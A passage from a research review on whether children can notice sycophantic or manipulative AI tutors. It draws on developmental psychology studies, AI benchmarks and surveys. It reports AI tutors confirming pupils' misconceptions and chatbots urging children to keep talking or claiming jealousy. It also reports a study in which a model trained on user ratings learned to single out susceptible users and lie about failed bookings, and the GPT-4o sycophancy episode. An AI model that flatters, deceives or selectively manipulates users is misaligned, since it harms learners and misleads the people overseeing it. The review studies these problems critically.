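It is hard to tell whether a tutor has given in. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two models as judges. Each read every conversation and labelled the tutor's last reply, and they disagreed about 530 replies (11.7%). The researchers read all 530 and decided that 520 were failures.

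As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 322 replies in which it had given in as a tutor. It also passed 200 of Claude's failures, so Kasneci and Kasneci think the judge's main problem is a lenient standard that lets warm, hedged replies through. Leniency may not be the full explanation, because the judge did flag 120 of Claude's replies. But Claude's failures were more often about advanced contexts, and failures of that kind may be easier to spot than a reassuring reply to a stressed student.

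The judges could also be wrong when they agreed. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed a random sample of the cases where the judges agreed and overturned ten passes among the 98 usable ones. Roughly 3,900 replies passed both judges. If a tenth of those were also failures, the true rate of giving in would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, and the reviewers had designed the benchmark themselves, so others might judge some replies differently.

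A child has a harder job than either judge. The judges had written definitions of each kind of failure, and their only task was to apply them. Maya would read the reply once, while doing her homework and hoping for good news.

### Young adults with a chatbot that always agrees

A search found no experiments that gave schoolchildren a deliberately sycophantic tutor. The nearest evidence is *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), which studied 24 undergraduates aged 20 to 23. The students knew the basics of machine learning and had to find out why two computer programs were making poor predictions. Each student used two chatbots for 10 to 15 minutes each, one that endorsed mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. The researchers did not tell the students that the chatbots differed.

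Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot, but only 5% with the agreeable one, a gain not significantly above zero. They asked the two chatbots similar questions and relied on them to a similar degree, so the difference came mostly from the chatbots' replies.

Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When an interviewer asked whether the chatbots had differed, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed nothing. Seven described a difference related to agreement, for example that one chatbot had only validated their ideas. The other five mentioned other differences, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations.

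Some students noticed that things had gone worse with the agreeable chatbot but blamed themselves, one of them for having asked uninformed questions. Attributing the problem to the tutor is the third of the four steps a child must take to act on an error, and these undergraduates failed to do it even though they had another chatbot for comparison. Another student rejected a correct explanation from the correcting chatbot, kept the misconception, and gave that chatbot a low reliability rating.

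An ordinary chatbot would probably do less damage, because Bo and colleagues designed the agreeable chatbot to endorse mistakes and encouraged students to put their own theories into their questions. The short sessions may also have made sycophancy harder to notice. Twelve students said they had seen chatbots in everyday life give inconsistent answers to keep agreeing, and a few treated an upbeat tone as a sign that the answer might be wrong.

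Adults seem to notice excessive praise. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many ChatGPT users found flattery irritating rather than harmful, and saw more danger in unconditional agreement. A learner can get used to ignoring "What a great question!" and still believe the tutor when it then says her method is fine.

Undergraduates have had more practice than ten-year-olds at doubting a source, and on average they should do better at this. But the ones in this study were beginners at the task, as Maya is at fractions, and one of them remarked that wrong information is easy to identify only if you know the field well.

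### Whose praise do young children believe?

Developmental psychologists have asked a similar question about human teachers. *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018) tested 40 children aged four and five. Each child first traced two shapes with a marker, and the experimenter put the tracings into envelopes before the child could study them.

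The child then watched two videos, each showing a different teacher looking at six tracings by a boy called Johnny. Three followed the lines well and three clearly didn't. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six. The other said it about the three good ones and called the rest "okay". Afterwards the experimenter took the child's own envelopes out of the room, then came back and said that each teacher had seen one tracing and thought it was great. The experimenter asked the child to choose her best tracing to take back and show to her own teacher.

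Of the 40 children, 29 (72.5%) chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised. Adults in a similar test did so 87% of the time. Both teachers used the same words about the child's work, so the children must have relied on how they had seen each teacher respond to Johnny's work.

Asaba and colleagues found that four-year-olds paid attention to whether praise fitted the work, not just to how rarely a teacher gave it. They showed 23 children a teacher who praised three out of six tracings but chose the three bad ones. Seventeen of the children still preferred the tracing that the sensible teacher had praised.

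The children discounted the overgenerous teacher's empty praise, but they didn't show that they understood why she gave it. When asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93% of the adults picked her, while the children were split almost evenly. The question may have confused them, since a teacher who gives useful feedback is being nice too.

### Praise with nothing to compare it with

Children in other experiments were far less discerning. Boseovski, Marble and Hughes (2017), in *Role of Expertise, Consensus, and Informational Valence in Children's Performance Judgments*, told 96 children aged four to eight about a child who had drawn a picture or played a song. An expert gave one verdict, and one or three non-experts gave the opposite verdict. The children generally believed whoever had liked the work. It made little difference whether that was the expert or how many non-experts there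 were.

Marble, Boseovski and Hill (2021), in *Is honesty always the best policy?*, describe a similar result from Heyman, Fu and Lee (2013). Children were more sceptical of a teacher who called a pupil's essay the worst in the class than of one who called it the best. As a rule for judging tutors, this is backwards. A tutor built only to satisfy its user would be more likely to overpraise an essay than to criticise it unfairly, so its criticism would usually be better evidence than its praise.

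This preference for good news doesn't seem to fade as children start school. In an earlier experiment that Marble and colleagues describe, a zookeeper and a motherly figure disagreed about an unfamiliar animal. Children aged three to five tended to believe the zookeeper, who was the expert, but those aged six and seven believed whoever said nice things about the animal. So as children get better at tracking who is accurate, they may also become more inclined to believe whatever is pleasant.

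Asaba and colleagues think the four-year-olds in their study did so well with the teachers because they could see the tracings. It is easy to see whether a line stays on a circle. The children in Boseovski's study never saw the drawing or heard the song, so they couldn't tell which verdict was right and believed the nicer one. The children aged six to eight did say they would rather learn from the expert, even when they had just rejected the expert's criticism.

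The best evidence for children of Maya's age comes from a study at a science museum in Amsterdam. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) asked 240 visitors aged 8 to 12 to copy a Van Gogh painting. Each child then received a handwritten note from a made-up "professional painter". Some notes called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", some called it "beautiful", and some gave no opinion. Children rated the lavish notes just as honest and sincere as the others, whether their self-esteem was high or low.

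Each child saw only one note, and none of them had seen the painter assess anyone else's drawing. A child with a new tutor is in much the same position. If the tutor calls her first essay extraordinary, she doesn't know whether it says that to everyone.

The praise also changed what the children did next. They could choose to draw hard figures and learn a lot, or easy ones with little risk of mistakes. Among children with low self-esteem, those who had read "incredibly beautiful" chose fewer hard figures than those who had read "beautiful". Among children with high self-esteem, the opposite was true. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that lavish praise sets a standard that an insecure child fears failing to meet.

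Adults tend to give this kind of praise to the children it discourages. In another study by the same researchers, 114 parents gave their children maths exercises at home, and the children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise. A tutor that praises more whenever a pupil sounds unhappy would repeat the parents' mistake. However, nobody has tested whether praise from a chatbot has the same effect as praise from a painter.

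Together, these experiments suggest that children can discount indiscriminate praise when they can compare it with the quality of the work. Maya, alone with one tutor, mostly can't make that comparison. She sees the tutor respond only to her own work, and she often asks for feedback because she doesn't know how good that work is. She also has no second teacher whose standards she could compare with the tutor's. If she can't make any of these comparisons, her situation is closer to that of the children in Boseovski's study than those in Asaba's, and we would predict that she will believe the praise.

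Whether children notice misplaced praise should depend on the subject. Such praise ought to stand out when a child can see the result of the work, as it seems to have done for the child in the Scratch lessons who remarked on the tutor's "great". An essay or a fraction on a worksheet doesn't show the child that something is wrong.

Children can also get a chance to compare later. If the tutor calls Maya's essay brilliant and her teacher gives it a middling mark, she has some evidence that the tutor praises too easily. Two friends who find the same compliment on both their screens have stronger evidence. The children in Asaba's study needed only six tracings per teacher, so a ten-year-old might catch on quickly once she had something to compare. But a mark that comes back a week later doesn't show which of the tutor's comments was too generous, and a child who rewrote the essay using the tutor's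 advice may blame the rewriting.

### Is it sometimes right to go easy on a child?

A pupil who has been told for the fifth time that she is wrong may close the tablet, and then the tutor can't teach her anything. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that strong correction can make some learners less willing to carry on, and that feedback sometimes lowers performance. One could therefore argue that a tutor acts reasonably when it reassures an upset pupil, giving up some of her accuracy to protect her morale. Teachers have no established method for this either. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, observe that psychologists know much less about how to criticise children effectively than about how to praise them.

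Kasneci and Kasneci reply that a tutor may be tactful and warm, may hedge, and may follow the conventions of a particular course. They count it as failing only if the student presses it to agree and it then confirms or substantially blurs a misconception it ought to correct.

Most of the evidence suggests that a tutor can soften its wording without giving up the correction. In a follow-up experiment by Boseovski and colleagues, children aged four to eight accepted an expert's criticism when the expert said the work needed "more work" instead of calling it "very bad". Giving a reason for the criticism may also help. Marble and colleagues told 121 children of the same ages about an expert who thought a classmate's work was bad. When the expert had promised to tell the truth, the six- to eight-year-olds thought the classmate should hear the expert's opinion.

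Brummelman's results support this too, because plain praise seemed to encourage children with low self-esteem to take on harder drawings. An insecure child may need some warmth from a tutor, but she doesn't need to hear that her work is incredible. The correcting chatbot in *Invisible Saboteurs* could open a correction with a compliment, as in "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". Students enjoyed it about as much as the agreeable chatbot and reported being more engaged in the task. But they were adults who received a gift card for a short experiment, so they had less reason to give up than a tired ten-year-old does.

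A good human tutor may let a mistake go while a pupil is close to tears and return to it five minutes later. EduFrameTrap conversations end with the tutor's second reply, so a tutor that comforted the pupil in that reply and would have corrected her in the next one would probably count as having given in. Whether waiting is wise depends on how often the correction follows and how many pupils would have quit without the pause. To find out, researchers would have to follow real pupils and record how long they kept working and whether they still held the misconception a week later.

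A delayed correction is also a problem for a child who is supposed to be checking the tutor, because the tutor seems to approve of her answer until the correction arrives. If Maya gets a comforting message about her answer of 4 and closes the app before the correction, she will hand in the 4 on Thursday, and she will probably be surer of it than if she had never asked.

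## Can children recognise manipulation?

Take the earlier example in which Maya wants to finish for the day and the tutor replies that it will be sad and that real mathematicians never stop here. To see through this reply, she has to understand three things:

1. Somebody has a goal, in this case that she should keep using the tutor.
2. That goal conflicts with her own, which is to stop and have dinner.
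3. The message serves that goal, which is why it mentions sadness at all.

Nearly all the experiments on how children come to understand manipulation used people or puppets. The evidence on AI products comes from asking children about their own experiences.

### Ill will, lies and tricks

Children take a speaker's kindness into account before they understand deception. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) tested children aged three to five in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*. Three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over an unkind one, but children did not understand until four that a speaker described to them as a liar was saying something false. They also began to recognise lies from the speaker's intention to deceive at about four, and kept improving until about six.

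A preference for kind speakers doesn't protect children from a pleasant manipulator, and tutors are nearly always pleasant. Slightly older children do better. The University of Girona's *Trusting the vigilant* describes a study in which children aged four to seven trusted liars and people with harmful intentions less than people who were simply mean.

Knowing that someone is a trickster doesn't always stop a child from taking their advice. New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011) describes an experiment by Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman with 90 children aged three to five. The children watched films of an adult introduced as either a "helper", who pointed other players towards a box of stickers, or a "tricker", who pointed them towards an empty box. The adult then told the child which of two boxes to choose. Three-year-olds trusted 94% of the helpers and 91% of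 the trickers. Four-year-olds could say who was lying but often still followed the tricker, and only the five-year-olds used what they had seen in the films when choosing a box themselves.

The five-year-olds had also become warier of honest people, trusting the helpers only 60% of the time. Some of their success against trickers may therefore have come from general suspicion.

Very young children can be slow to recognise that someone is misleading them. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game in which an adult, whom the experimenters called "tricky", pointed to an empty bowl ten times in a row and kept the sticker whenever the child picked that bowl. The three-year-olds saw where the sticker was after every round but still did not learn to choose the other bowl.

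According to Mascaro and Morin, adults are also bad at detecting lies from behaviour alone, even in people they know well, and no simple sign such as shifty eyes reliably reveals a liar. A listener does better to ask what the speaker stands to gain.

### Working out a motive

In those experiments, somebody told the children that the speaker was tricky or showed them the tricks, which nobody will do for Maya. *Why should I trust you?* (Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2018) tested whether 95 children aged five and seven could work out a motive for themselves.

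Each child had to find a ball in one of two boxes, and a partner could see where the experimenter hid it. In the cooperative version, both players won a sticker if the child found the ball. In the competitive version, the partner won a sticker only if the child failed. The children practised and then had to answer questions about who would win what. Next, the experimenter left the room, and a puppet that had taken over as partner whispered a false location for the ball and said it hoped to win a sticker. After the child chose a box, the puppet gave a hint in another round. The table shows how many children chose the box the puppet hadn't named.

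| | Cooperative partner | Competitive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds, first hint | 0 of 24 | 6 of 23 |
| Five-year-olds, second hint | 13 of 24 | 20 of 23 |
| Seven-year-olds, first hint | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Seven-year-olds, second hint | 21 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Children of both ages took the motive into account, but most still followed the rival puppet's first hint. They had just explained that the puppet wanted a sticker and would get one only if the child lost, but they failed to connect the hint to that goal. Afterwards, though, 21 of the 22 seven-year-olds who judged the rival's hint said it was a deliberate trick.

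*Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that children of the Hai||om, a people of Namibia, mistrust rivals, as German schoolchildren do.

A warning seems to help children recognise manipulation. Stengelin and colleagues describe an earlier game whose rules called for a hint from an adult who would profit from the child's mistake. About half of the five-year-olds and nearly all of the seven-year-olds doubted the first hint. Stengelin and colleagues think the rules alerted them to the possibility of deception. Google's warning to parents about Gemini only partly does this, because it covers mistakes but not motives.

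### Lies, mistakes and bias

By Maya's age, children do allow for self-interest when they can see it. In *The Development of Cynicism*, Mills and Keil (2005) told children stories about characters who stood to win a prize. *You would say that* (Jarrett, 2005) gives the example of Michael, who runs a race with an unclear finish. Children of about eight and ten were more likely to believe Michael if he said he had lost than if he said he had won. Six-year-olds did the reverse, apparently because they assumed that a boy who wants to win will win.

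In a second experiment, the children learned that a character's claim was false and had to choose an explanation. Even six-year-olds tended to call a false claim a lie if it served the character's interests. Only the oldest children, who were about 12, often chose bias, meaning that Michael had honestly misjudged the finish because he wanted to win.

Of these explanations, bias may come closest to describing a manipulative tutor. A tutor can manipulate Maya without anyone at the company deciding to deceive her, because training on users' feedback can favour replies that keep children talking. A ten-year-old who thinks false claims are either lies or mistakes may ask herself whether her tutor would lie to her, decide that it wouldn't, and not consider whether it is biased.

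### True but incomplete

A tutor can also mislead a child by leaving something out. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes how Gweon and colleagues (2014) tested whether six- and seven-year-olds notice this. Some children played with a toy until they had found all four things it could do, while others had a nearly identical toy that did only one. Each group then watched a puppet "teacher" show another puppet one function of their toy. The children who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher much less helpful than the children whose toy had only one.

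In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated a new toy. Children who had caught him leaving things out explored the new toy more thoroughly than children who had seen a complete demonstration. Like good overseers, the first group stopped assuming that he had shown them everything, without rejecting what he had shown them.

Younger children need a comparison to judge a teacher who leaves things out. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) showed children one teacher who demonstrated all four functions of a toy and another who demonstrated only one. Six- and seven-year-olds rated the less informative teacher lower regardless of which teacher they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the complete demonstration first. Gweon and Asaba suggest that younger children have trouble thinking of what else the teacher could have shown.

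Older pupils have the same trouble whenever a subject is new to them. Suppose Maya asks her tutor how to prepare for a test, and it recommends five more practice sessions with itself but doesn't mention the exercises and answers at the back of her textbook. Everything it tells her is true, and she could catch the omission only if she already knew about the exercises. The children in the toy experiments could catch omissions because they already knew everything the toy did.

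An omission is also weak evidence of motive, because the teacher may not have known about the other functions. Melissa Koenig, a psychologist outside the research team, told MIT News that it remained an open question whether children can distinguish ignorance from an intention to mislead.

### Does recognising an advert protect a child?

Advertising is the most familiar example of a friendly message that serves a company's interests. By about age eight, most children can tell a television advert from a programme and are beginning to understand what adverts are for (Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal, 2016, *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*).

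Children understand that an advert is meant to sell something before they understand that it is meant to change what they like. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) includes an Australian study in which children aged 4 to 12 saw a McDonald's advert. Even among the 11- and 12-year-olds, only 40% understood the attempt to persuade them.

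Understanding doesn't seem to protect children much either. Packer and colleagues reviewed 38 articles on people aged 6 to 17 and found that a better understanding of advertising did not reduce its effect on their attitudes to brands and products. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* reports a study in which some children saw a notice that a video contained advertising. The 28 who remembered the notice were better at recognising the advertising and its purpose than the 50 who had seen no notice, but they wanted the product about as much and were more likely to remember the brand.

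One reason may be that children don't use what they know. Rozendaal and colleagues argue that adverts work largely through feelings, and that children under 12 often need a reminder before they apply their knowledge. Markman found a similar need for prompting when children were given essays that contradicted themselves.

Rozendaal and colleagues tried two such reminders with 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10. Before a commercial for Nutella, a cartoon monster told some of them that commercials are meant to make you like and buy products. Others heard that commercials aren't always fair and are sometimes untrue. The reminder about selling had no protective effect. The one about unfairness made children more sceptical of the commercial, and the more sceptical children wanted Nutella less.

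The experiment measured how much children doubted one commercial. It didn't test whether they could tell a fair commercial from an unfair one, so it doesn't show that the same warning would help them judge what an AI tutor tells them. Children lose very little by distrusting all adverts, but if the warning made them distrust everything their tutor said, they would miss out on the lessons too.

### The stranger who knew the right names

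A manipulator doesn't have to say anything false to be believed, and telling the truth first can make the manipulation work better. For example, in Mou and colleagues' first stranger experiment, described earlier, a woman the children didn't know named their parents and invited the children out to a car to fetch a present. The researchers repeated the experiment with a man and another 60 children.

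Among the five- and six-year-olds, 4 of 15 left with the man when he got the names right and 1 of 15 when he got them wrong. Across both experiments, 11 of 30 children this age left with a stranger who got the names right, compared with 2 of 30 when the names were wrong. Those who left with the man hesitated for less than four seconds on average. *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, an earlier field study of 240 children aged three to six, also found that children were less willing to leave with a woman who got her facts wrong.

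Accuracy made no clear difference to the three- and four-year-olds. 7 of 15 left with the man when the names were right and 11 of 15 when they were wrong, a gap that could easily be chance. The older children were much safer overall, but because they trusted selectively, a stranger who got the names right could win them over more easily than one who got them wrong.

The children seem to have treated the stranger's knowledge of their parents' names as a sign of goodwill. It was no evidence of that, since real abductors can find out names too. A pupil could make the same mistake with a tutor that has been right about fractions for months. She has good reason to believe its next answer about fractions, but its record gives her little reason to believe it when it says that she should do another half hour tonight or that she needn't bother her teacher with a question.

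A rule may have protected the children best. All 34 children who refused to go with the man had learned from both their parents and their kindergarten not to leave with strangers, compared with 6 of the 23 who left with him. Older children are more likely to have learned the rule, so age may explain part of the difference. But a child can follow such a rule without deciding whether a stranger is honest. Maya's father could give her a similar rule, such as closing the tutor when the worksheet is done, whatever the tutor says.

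### What Australian children report about chatbots

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often children meet this sort of behaviour in AI products. Its survey for the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, covered 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Of these, 1,539 had used an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or an AI companion, such as Character.AI. Companies market AI companions as a source of friendship or emotional support.

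Among those users, 13% reported at least one kind of controlling behaviour:

| What the assistant or companion did | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Tried to keep the child talking | 8% |
| Suggested that it was the only one who really understood the child | 5% |
| Suggested that the child wouldn't be okay without it | 4% |
| Tried to boss the child around | 4% |
| Said it was jealous of time spent with friends or family | 3% |

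The survey didn't cover AI tutors separately, and its figures combine assistants with companions. Appeals to friendship and jealousy sound more like companions, which companies often design to seem caring or intimate. But some of the reports must be about assistants, because about 200 children reported controlling behaviour and only 8% of those surveyed, or about 156, had ever used a companion. Even if all the companion users were among those 200, roughly 40 of the 200 had used only assistants. The same can't be shown for individual survey items. About 123 children said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking, and all of them could have been companion users.

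The true rates could be higher or lower. The survey misses any manipulation that a child didn't notice. A child might also say that a chatbot had tried to keep her talking when it had only ended its answer with a routine question. Nobody checked the conversations, and the researchers recruited the children through their parents from an online panel.

Many of these children do not sharply separate a homework helper from a friend. Half of those who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social, such as getting advice about a situation or talking about their feelings. Among users aged 10 to 12, 21% had hung out or chatted with an assistant or companion a bit as they would with a friend, compared with 15% of teenagers.

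Of the children who had talked to ChatGPT about quite personal things, only 9% had done so from the first use, while 34% began after using it a few times and 35% after using it a lot. Herbert and colleagues suggest that children start with practical tasks and become more personal as they grow familiar with the chatbot and perhaps come to trust it. If so, a chatbot's help with homework could earn trust that the child then extends to quite different matters, as the stranger's correct names did. The survey can't show that good answers caused the change, since children may simply get used to a program.

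Whether a child tells anyone about manipulation probably depends on how it feels. Among children who had felt something negative because of a chatbot, 63% had told a real person about it at least some of the time. But 62% of all users had felt reassured or proved right by a chatbot, and 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted. Most of those feelings are presumably harmless, but if a chatbot tells a child that it understands her better than anyone else, she may enjoy it and not complain. Herbert and colleagues cite an American survey of 9- to 17-year-olds in which about one in ten AI users sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

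### Is manipulation harder to catch than an error?

Children will probably catch less of a tutor's manipulation than of its factual errors. The puppet wanted a sticker, Michael wanted a prize and the commercial was for chocolate spread, but a tutor has no visible stake. The goal behind its messages may belong to the company that made it, which Maya has never dealt with and which may earn more if she uses the tutor for longer. She would have to know about that goal before she could ask whether a message served it.

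The conflict is also hard to see because the company's interests and Maya's mostly agree. Her parents are more likely to keep paying for a tutor that teaches her fractions, so the company benefits when she learns them. Their interests conflict only at certain moments, such as when she has practised enough and would be better off going to bed.

Children also tend to find out about errors. In Stengelin's game the child opened an empty box, and Maya's worksheet will come back with the 4 marked wrong. But nobody will tell her that half an hour with a tutor was unnecessary, or about the textbook exercises the tutor didn't mention.

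Children sharply lose trust in someone who openly misleads them, which is the best evidence against the prediction. After one false hint, 20 of 23 five-year-olds and 22 of 24 seven-year-olds rejected their rival's next one. In the word game by Flanagan and colleagues, children also lost trust fastest in the woman who boasted of tricking them. A tutor caught in an obvious trick might therefore lose a child's trust faster than one that made an honest mistake. However, almost as many seven-year-olds rejected the second hint from the cooperative partner, who had no reason to lie. Much of this reaction is therefore to the error rather than the deceit.

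Young children may also find it easier to reject misleading information from a machine than from a person. Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013), in *Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice*, found that three- and four-year-olds were better at rejecting such information when they took it for a mechanical cue than when they took it for someone's advice. It is hard to say which way a child would see a chatbot's answers, since a chatbot is a machine that gives advice in sentences.

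The prediction seems too simple, because some manipulation is easier to notice than an error. Maya knows when she wants to stop, so she can notice that the tutor is asking her to stay without knowing any maths. This may be why some of the Australian children could report that a chatbot had tried to keep them talking. At ten, Maya might just find it funny that a maths program claims to be sad.

She has no such advantage when the message suits her. If the tutor tells her she is too clever to need her teacher's method, or offers one more round while she is enjoying herself, the message doesn't conflict with what she wants. The prediction is more convincing for this kind of manipulation, and for omissions, than for a clumsy plea to stay. None of the studies above compared the two abilities directly. Researchers could do so by putting wrong sums, flattering nudges and open pleas into the same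 tutor and recording which ones the same children object to.

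## What happens when a tutor learns from children's reactions?

When Maya doesn't notice that her tutor is wrong, she hands in a wrong answer, and the harm mostly ends there. But she found the explanation friendly and clear, so she might well have clicked thumbs up. If the developer treats such clicks as a sign of a good explanation and trains the next version of the tutor on them, that version will be slightly more likely to give every child explanations like the one that misled Maya.

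### From a reaction to a changed tutor

The loop has three steps, and it starts again each time the developer releases a new version.

1. **A child reacts.** She clicks a thumb, stays for another ten minutes, comes back the next day or answers the next question.
2. **The developer turns the reaction into a score.** A reply that earned a thumbs up counts as a good reply, for example.
3. **The developer changes the tutor to score higher.** One way is preference-based training, which adjusts the model towards the kinds of reply that people rated highly. Another is to give two versions to different groups of users and keep the one with the better numbers.

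The second step is the weak one, because each reaction can have more than one cause.

| Reaction | Good cause | Bad cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The explanation was clear and correct | The tutor agreed with her mistake |
| Long session | She was working hard | The tutor begged her to stay |
| Return visit | Yesterday's help worked | The tutor does her homework for her |
| Right answer to the next question | She has understood | The tutor gave the answer away or picked an easier question |

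Ratings, session length and return visits measure a child's approval or engagement, and a tutor that adapts to approval learns what she enjoys. Correct answers are better evidence of teaching, because liking an answer doesn't make it correct. A tutor that adapts to her answers on test items learns what she can do, but even a correct answer is weak evidence if the tutor was helping her when she gave it.

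### When agreeing pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child holds a misconception in 30% of her turns. She likes 90% of the replies that agree with her and 60% of those that correct her. She is right in the other 70% of turns, so even an honest tutor agrees with her then.

A tutor that always corrects her misconceptions earns her approval in 81% of turns:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

Now take a tutor that always agrees. Let s be the chance that she sees through a false agreement and marks it down. The tutor's score is:

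0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − s) = 0.63 + 0.27(1 − s)

The agreeable tutor scores 0.90 if the child never sees through it and 0.63 if she always does. If s is how often she sees through it, the two tutors tie when 0.27(1 − s) = 0.18, so s is one third. When s is lower than that, training for approval favours the agreeable tutor.

Which tutor wins depends on s, the share of false agreements the child sees through, and on how much less she likes correction than agreement. How often she is mistaken affects only the size of the gap. A child who doesn't mind being corrected can be much less vigilant. If she liked correction 80% of the time, she would need to see through only about 11% of false agreements for the honest tutor to win.

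Maya would probably object to far fewer than one third of the errors that repeat her own. Based on the pupils who judged Pepper's answers, a rough guess for a child like her is about 4%. At that rate the agreeable tutor scores 0.89, and an honest tutor could match it only if she liked about 86% of its corrections.

Children also differ in how trusting they are. Suppose the trusting half see through 10% of false agreements and the sceptical half see through 80%.

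| Tutor | Trusting children | Sceptical children | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always corrects | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Always agrees | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Agrees only with trusting children | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The third tutor scores highest, and training can produce it. A developer who compared only the first two would see only that the honest one scores higher. The third tutor is also the hardest to catch, because it never falsely agrees with the children who would complain about it.

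### Models that learned whom to please

A model can learn to behave like the third tutor. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models. The chatbot behaved well at first, but after a few rounds of training it encouraged users' harmful habits when they wanted encouragement and told users that a failed booking had gone through.

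The researchers then made only some users susceptible, mostly by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their bad habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

The remedies worked only partly. When a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change after the training, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

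The study used small chatbots that are now old, and it tested them on simulated users, not people. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the users' susceptibility into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that training on users' reactions can teach a model to single out susceptible people, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in real products. Nobody has run the experiment with a tutor and children. If a tutor did learn to sort children, it could use their spelling, questions and apologies, which reveal roughly how old and how confident they are.

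Later work with real users found milder versions of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love Reactions" from users. Affectionate goodbyes had often earned them, so the model began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" When the developers weighted the reactions heavily, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. With a moderate weight, it rose to 2.0%, and the model didn't repeat itself in the same way.

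*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve a chatbot already in public use, decided against training directly on such signals. In a small study, predictions of whether users would click thumbs up or keep talking mostly agreed with the project's main measure of quality. But users often withheld a thumbs up from a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The project kept the predictions as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

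A bias against questions would be especially harmful in a tutor. The best reply to Maya might be to ask whether 4/10 is more or less than a half. If pupils behave like those users, Maya would leave that question unrated and click thumbs up on the reply that finally told her the answer is 6. Training on her clicks would then make the tutor ask fewer questions and give more answers.

### The ChatGPT update that agreed too much

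The best-documented case in a major product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had changed the model's instructions in response, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

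The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody has shown that they would have caused it alone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

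Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company followed the users' approval over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

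The trial had the same flaw as the training. If users like a model partly because it agrees with them, asking more users whether they like it can't reveal the problem. The company would have needed a measure that didn't depend on their approval.

User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem after the release, and the company points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Developers can learn what went wrong by reading the conversations behind the complaints. But using the same feedback as a training target can be harmful, because rewarding a model for avoiding complaints may teach it to avoid them without fixing what caused them.

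A children's tutor with the same fault might stay in use longer, because pupils would be judging it on subjects they had only begun to learn, whereas adults judged ChatGPT on many subjects they knew well. No company has published a comparable account of a children's product, so this is a prediction.

### Feeling that you have learned

A developer could ask pupils how much they learned instead of whether they liked a reply. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared pupils' answers to that question with their exam results.

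Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17) took part at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both parts counted towards the pupils' grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising:

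- **Books only:** pupils used their notes and textbook.
- **GPT Base:** pupils used a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, with instructions to help them solve the problem.
- **GPT Tutor:** pupils used the same model with extra instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes.

The scores below are out of 100. Those for the two chatbots come from adding their estimated effects to the average for books only.

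| | Practice score | Exam score | How pupils thought the exam had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4 | 32.1 | (comparison group) |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | About the same as books only |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | Better than books only |

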